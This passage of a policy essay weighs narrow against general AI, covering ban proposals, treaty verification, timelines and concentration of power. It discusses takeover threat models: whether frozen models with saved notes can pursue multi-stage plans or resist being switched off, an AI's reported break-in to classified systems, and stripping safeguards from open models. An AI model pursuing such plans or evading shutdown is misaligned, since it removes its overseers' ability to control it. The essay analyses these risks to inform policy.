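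General models have also become a threat in computer security, one of the two fields Szabo thought most worth studying. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI writes that Anthropic withheld its general model Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. He quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The article doesn't describe the conditions of that test, so it's hard to know how a real attack would have gone.

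Szabo hoped that mathematics could make an attacker's intelligence irrelevant. If no feasible computation can break a cipher, the attacker's goals don't matter either. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for any attacker to try, however intelligent. But intruders often get in by other routes, such as a stolen password or a badly configured server. Szabo's argument is a good reason to extend mathematical security to ordinary software, which Aguirre also wants governments to pay for.

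Szabo also wanted to concentrate on specialised systems because people could study them. He approved of spending money on the threat from asteroids because astronomers can calculate the odds from data, engineers can test solutions, and further observations reduce the uncertainty. He thought general AI did not meet these criteria. That was a reasonable view in 2012, but researchers can now measure how well a frontier model breaks into computers and check whether a safeguard stops it. Estimates of the odds of an AI takeover are still mostly guesswork.

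### Can a model with frozen parameters carry out a plan?

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* argues on technical grounds that narrow systems can't take over. Developers freeze a network's weights, or parameters, when they deploy it, so it can't form new memories. The essay concludes that a frozen network can't carry out a plan with several stages, because it has no record of which steps it has completed, and that it couldn't form a strategy to stop people from turning it off.

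But a language model's next output depends on two things:

next output = f(parameters, text so far)

Only the model's parameters are frozen. After each step, the surrounding software can add the model's output and its results to the text, so the next call includes a record of what has happened. This is how a chat model can refer to something a user wrote an hour ago.

Agents in 2026 make much more use of this. An agent's software typically calls a model repeatedly, keeps a log of the model's actions and lets the model save notes to read later. If the program restarts while an agent is copying a company's files, the agent can read its note that the first 40 folders are finished and continue from there. OpenAI's agents have completed tasks lasting several hours, though often with human help. The claim that a frozen model can't follow a multi-stage plan is therefore wrong for such systems.

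A system may not even need notes. A robot vacuum cleaner without memory can eventually clean a whole room because the dirt it has collected is no longer on the floor. Similarly, an agent can see that an account already exists and move on to the next step.

The claim would be stronger if operators deleted all text after each call and prevented the model from writing anything it could later read. That would make long plans much harder, along with most of the work people want agents to do. This precaution also doesn't depend on how narrow the model is. Developers normally freeze the parameters of frontier models in use too, and they could run a general model without memory or let a narrow one save notes.

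The main concern about AGI in the essay is that a system could keep adding skills without limit, and freezing its parameters makes that harder. A frozen model can follow written instructions for a new skill, but practising the skill doesn't change its parameters. Developers can still retrain it later on records of its work.

### Giving up general AI on purpose

Szabo expected the market to make general AI irrelevant. Aguirre and ControlAI, by contrast, want governments to prevent the most powerful kinds, especially superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

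Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and his "Tool AI" doesn't combine all three. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but not very capable or autonomous, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful than these but also riskier. He would allow general systems up to about human level, as well as collections of components that people can monitor, so his proposal is less restrictive than a rule that all AI must be narrow.

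Aguirre thinks that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. People have barely begun to use what current systems can do, and many of the systems that outperform humans are narrow. Physics and medicine already have human experts, who can work much faster with better tools. He admits that some cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone can still benefit later, whereas a disaster might be irreversible.

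The tests described earlier suggest that freezing general models would set back work that depends on language and reasoning much more than chess engines, protein models and weather forecasts, which would lose very little. If regulators had frozen general models at OpenAI's o1, for example, specialisation could have recovered only about half of what the next general model gained in programming contests. Derived specialists would also improve more slowly, because the general models they are built from would no longer get better.

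ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then establish international oversight that could survive rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti also made the case for narrow AI.

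One of the plan's conditions is that AI systems mustn't play a major part in improving other AI systems. A critic objected in 2024 that the boundary was very unclear. An AI would be allowed to correct a programmer's typing errors, but it was unclear whether it could write a short program that searches for better training settings. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only systems found by mathematical optimisation, not software written by people. The critic pointed out that this still seems to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT.

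The condition could be a particular problem for specialised systems. Read strictly, it might forbid distilling a large model into a small one, which is one of the cheapest ways to make narrow tools. A workable version would probably have to distinguish making a small specialist from making a more capable general model.

Any limit on generality also needs a way to count tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or simply predicting the next token, and how general it looks depends on the description chosen. They also complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they compare to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye surgeon can. If they are right, correcting this would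 be a much easier first step than negotiating a treaty.

### If a rival doesn't give it up

The main objection to these proposals is that a country that keeps to narrow tools may fall behind one that doesn't. How serious this is depends on how much capability the first country gives up. If Szabo was right, it gives up very little, so countries could easily keep to a ban on general systems but would hardly need one. If general systems can do much more than narrow tools, a ban could matter a lot, but rivals would have a strong reason to cheat.

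Suppose a government gains b from secretly breaking an agreement and loses s if others catch it before it benefits. Cheating pays if the chance of detection is less than

b / (b + s)

If the penalty is worth $100 billion and the gain $10 billion, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is $1 trillion, the chance has to be at least 91%.

Miotti argues that detection is feasible because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres also show up in satellite images. Keep the Future Human proposes building limits into the chips themselves, such as a list of the other chips each one may connect to, or a meter that stops it when its licence runs out. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller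 hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a detailed plan to limit cheating, in which the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and chip factories until each was confident of locating at least 98.5% of the other's chips. A country with ten million chips could still hide up to 150,000. Whether that would be enough to build something dangerous would depend on how efficient training had become by then.

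Plan A comes from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out, and in the group's scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

Aguirre also disputes that winning the race would be an advantage. He says the United States and China are competing over "which nation superintelligence gets first", because he expects such systems to take power from their owners. A government that agreed with him would have nothing to gain by cheating, but one that thought it had a good chance of staying in control might still race. Systems well short of superintelligence also already have military uses.

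Miotti answers the objection by pointing to nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But several countries have built them since then, so the comparison offers more hope of restraining the use of a dangerous technology than of preventing its development.

Even so, a ban has some political support. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). But the bill would still have to pass, and a national law alone wouldn't bind other countries.

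### Timelines and concentration of power

If separately trained specialised systems completely outcompeted general ones, general AI would probably arrive later because its developers would have less revenue to spend on it. Suppose the next major advance requires ten times today's spending. Developers whose spending triples every year would reach that level in about two years, while those whose spending grows by half each year would need almost six. This delay is substantial, but it doesn't make general AI impossible, and specialised systems that design chips or write software could shorten it.

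Specialised systems wouldn't necessarily spread power more evenly, because one company can own thousands of them. Szabo imagined people living on income from shares in the companies that owned the machines. Those without shares would work in jobs such as nail care until they had saved enough to buy some. He thought this could work as long as property rights were secure, but it would leave people without savings in a weak position.

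If general systems displaced most specialised ones, more capable models would probably arrive sooner, because revenue from ordinary office work would fund the research. Control of AI would also be more concentrated, because few companies can afford to train general systems. Aguirre worries that power could end up with those companies, with governments or with the AI systems themselves.

If general and specialised systems coexisted in the long run, developers of general systems would still earn money from planning and unusual tasks, so progress towards more capable systems would continue, perhaps more slowly. The company that controlled the system dividing up the work could hold much of the power, because it could see whole projects and decide which specialists received business, even if it did little of the work itself.

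If most specialists are derived from a few general models, their success needn't delay general AI, because some of what customers pay for specialists can go to the developers of the parent models. The market might also look much less concentrated than it is. If 10,000 specialists came from only five parent models, one developer's decision could affect thousands of products. Miotti writes that US export controls forced Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable 5, a less powerful version, in 2026. Any product that relied solely on either model would have stopped working.

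Open parent models would reduce this dependence, but Aguirre doubts they would spread power much, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He adds that anyone who downloads an open model can usually remove its safeguards, so making AI less concentrated this way could make it harder to control.
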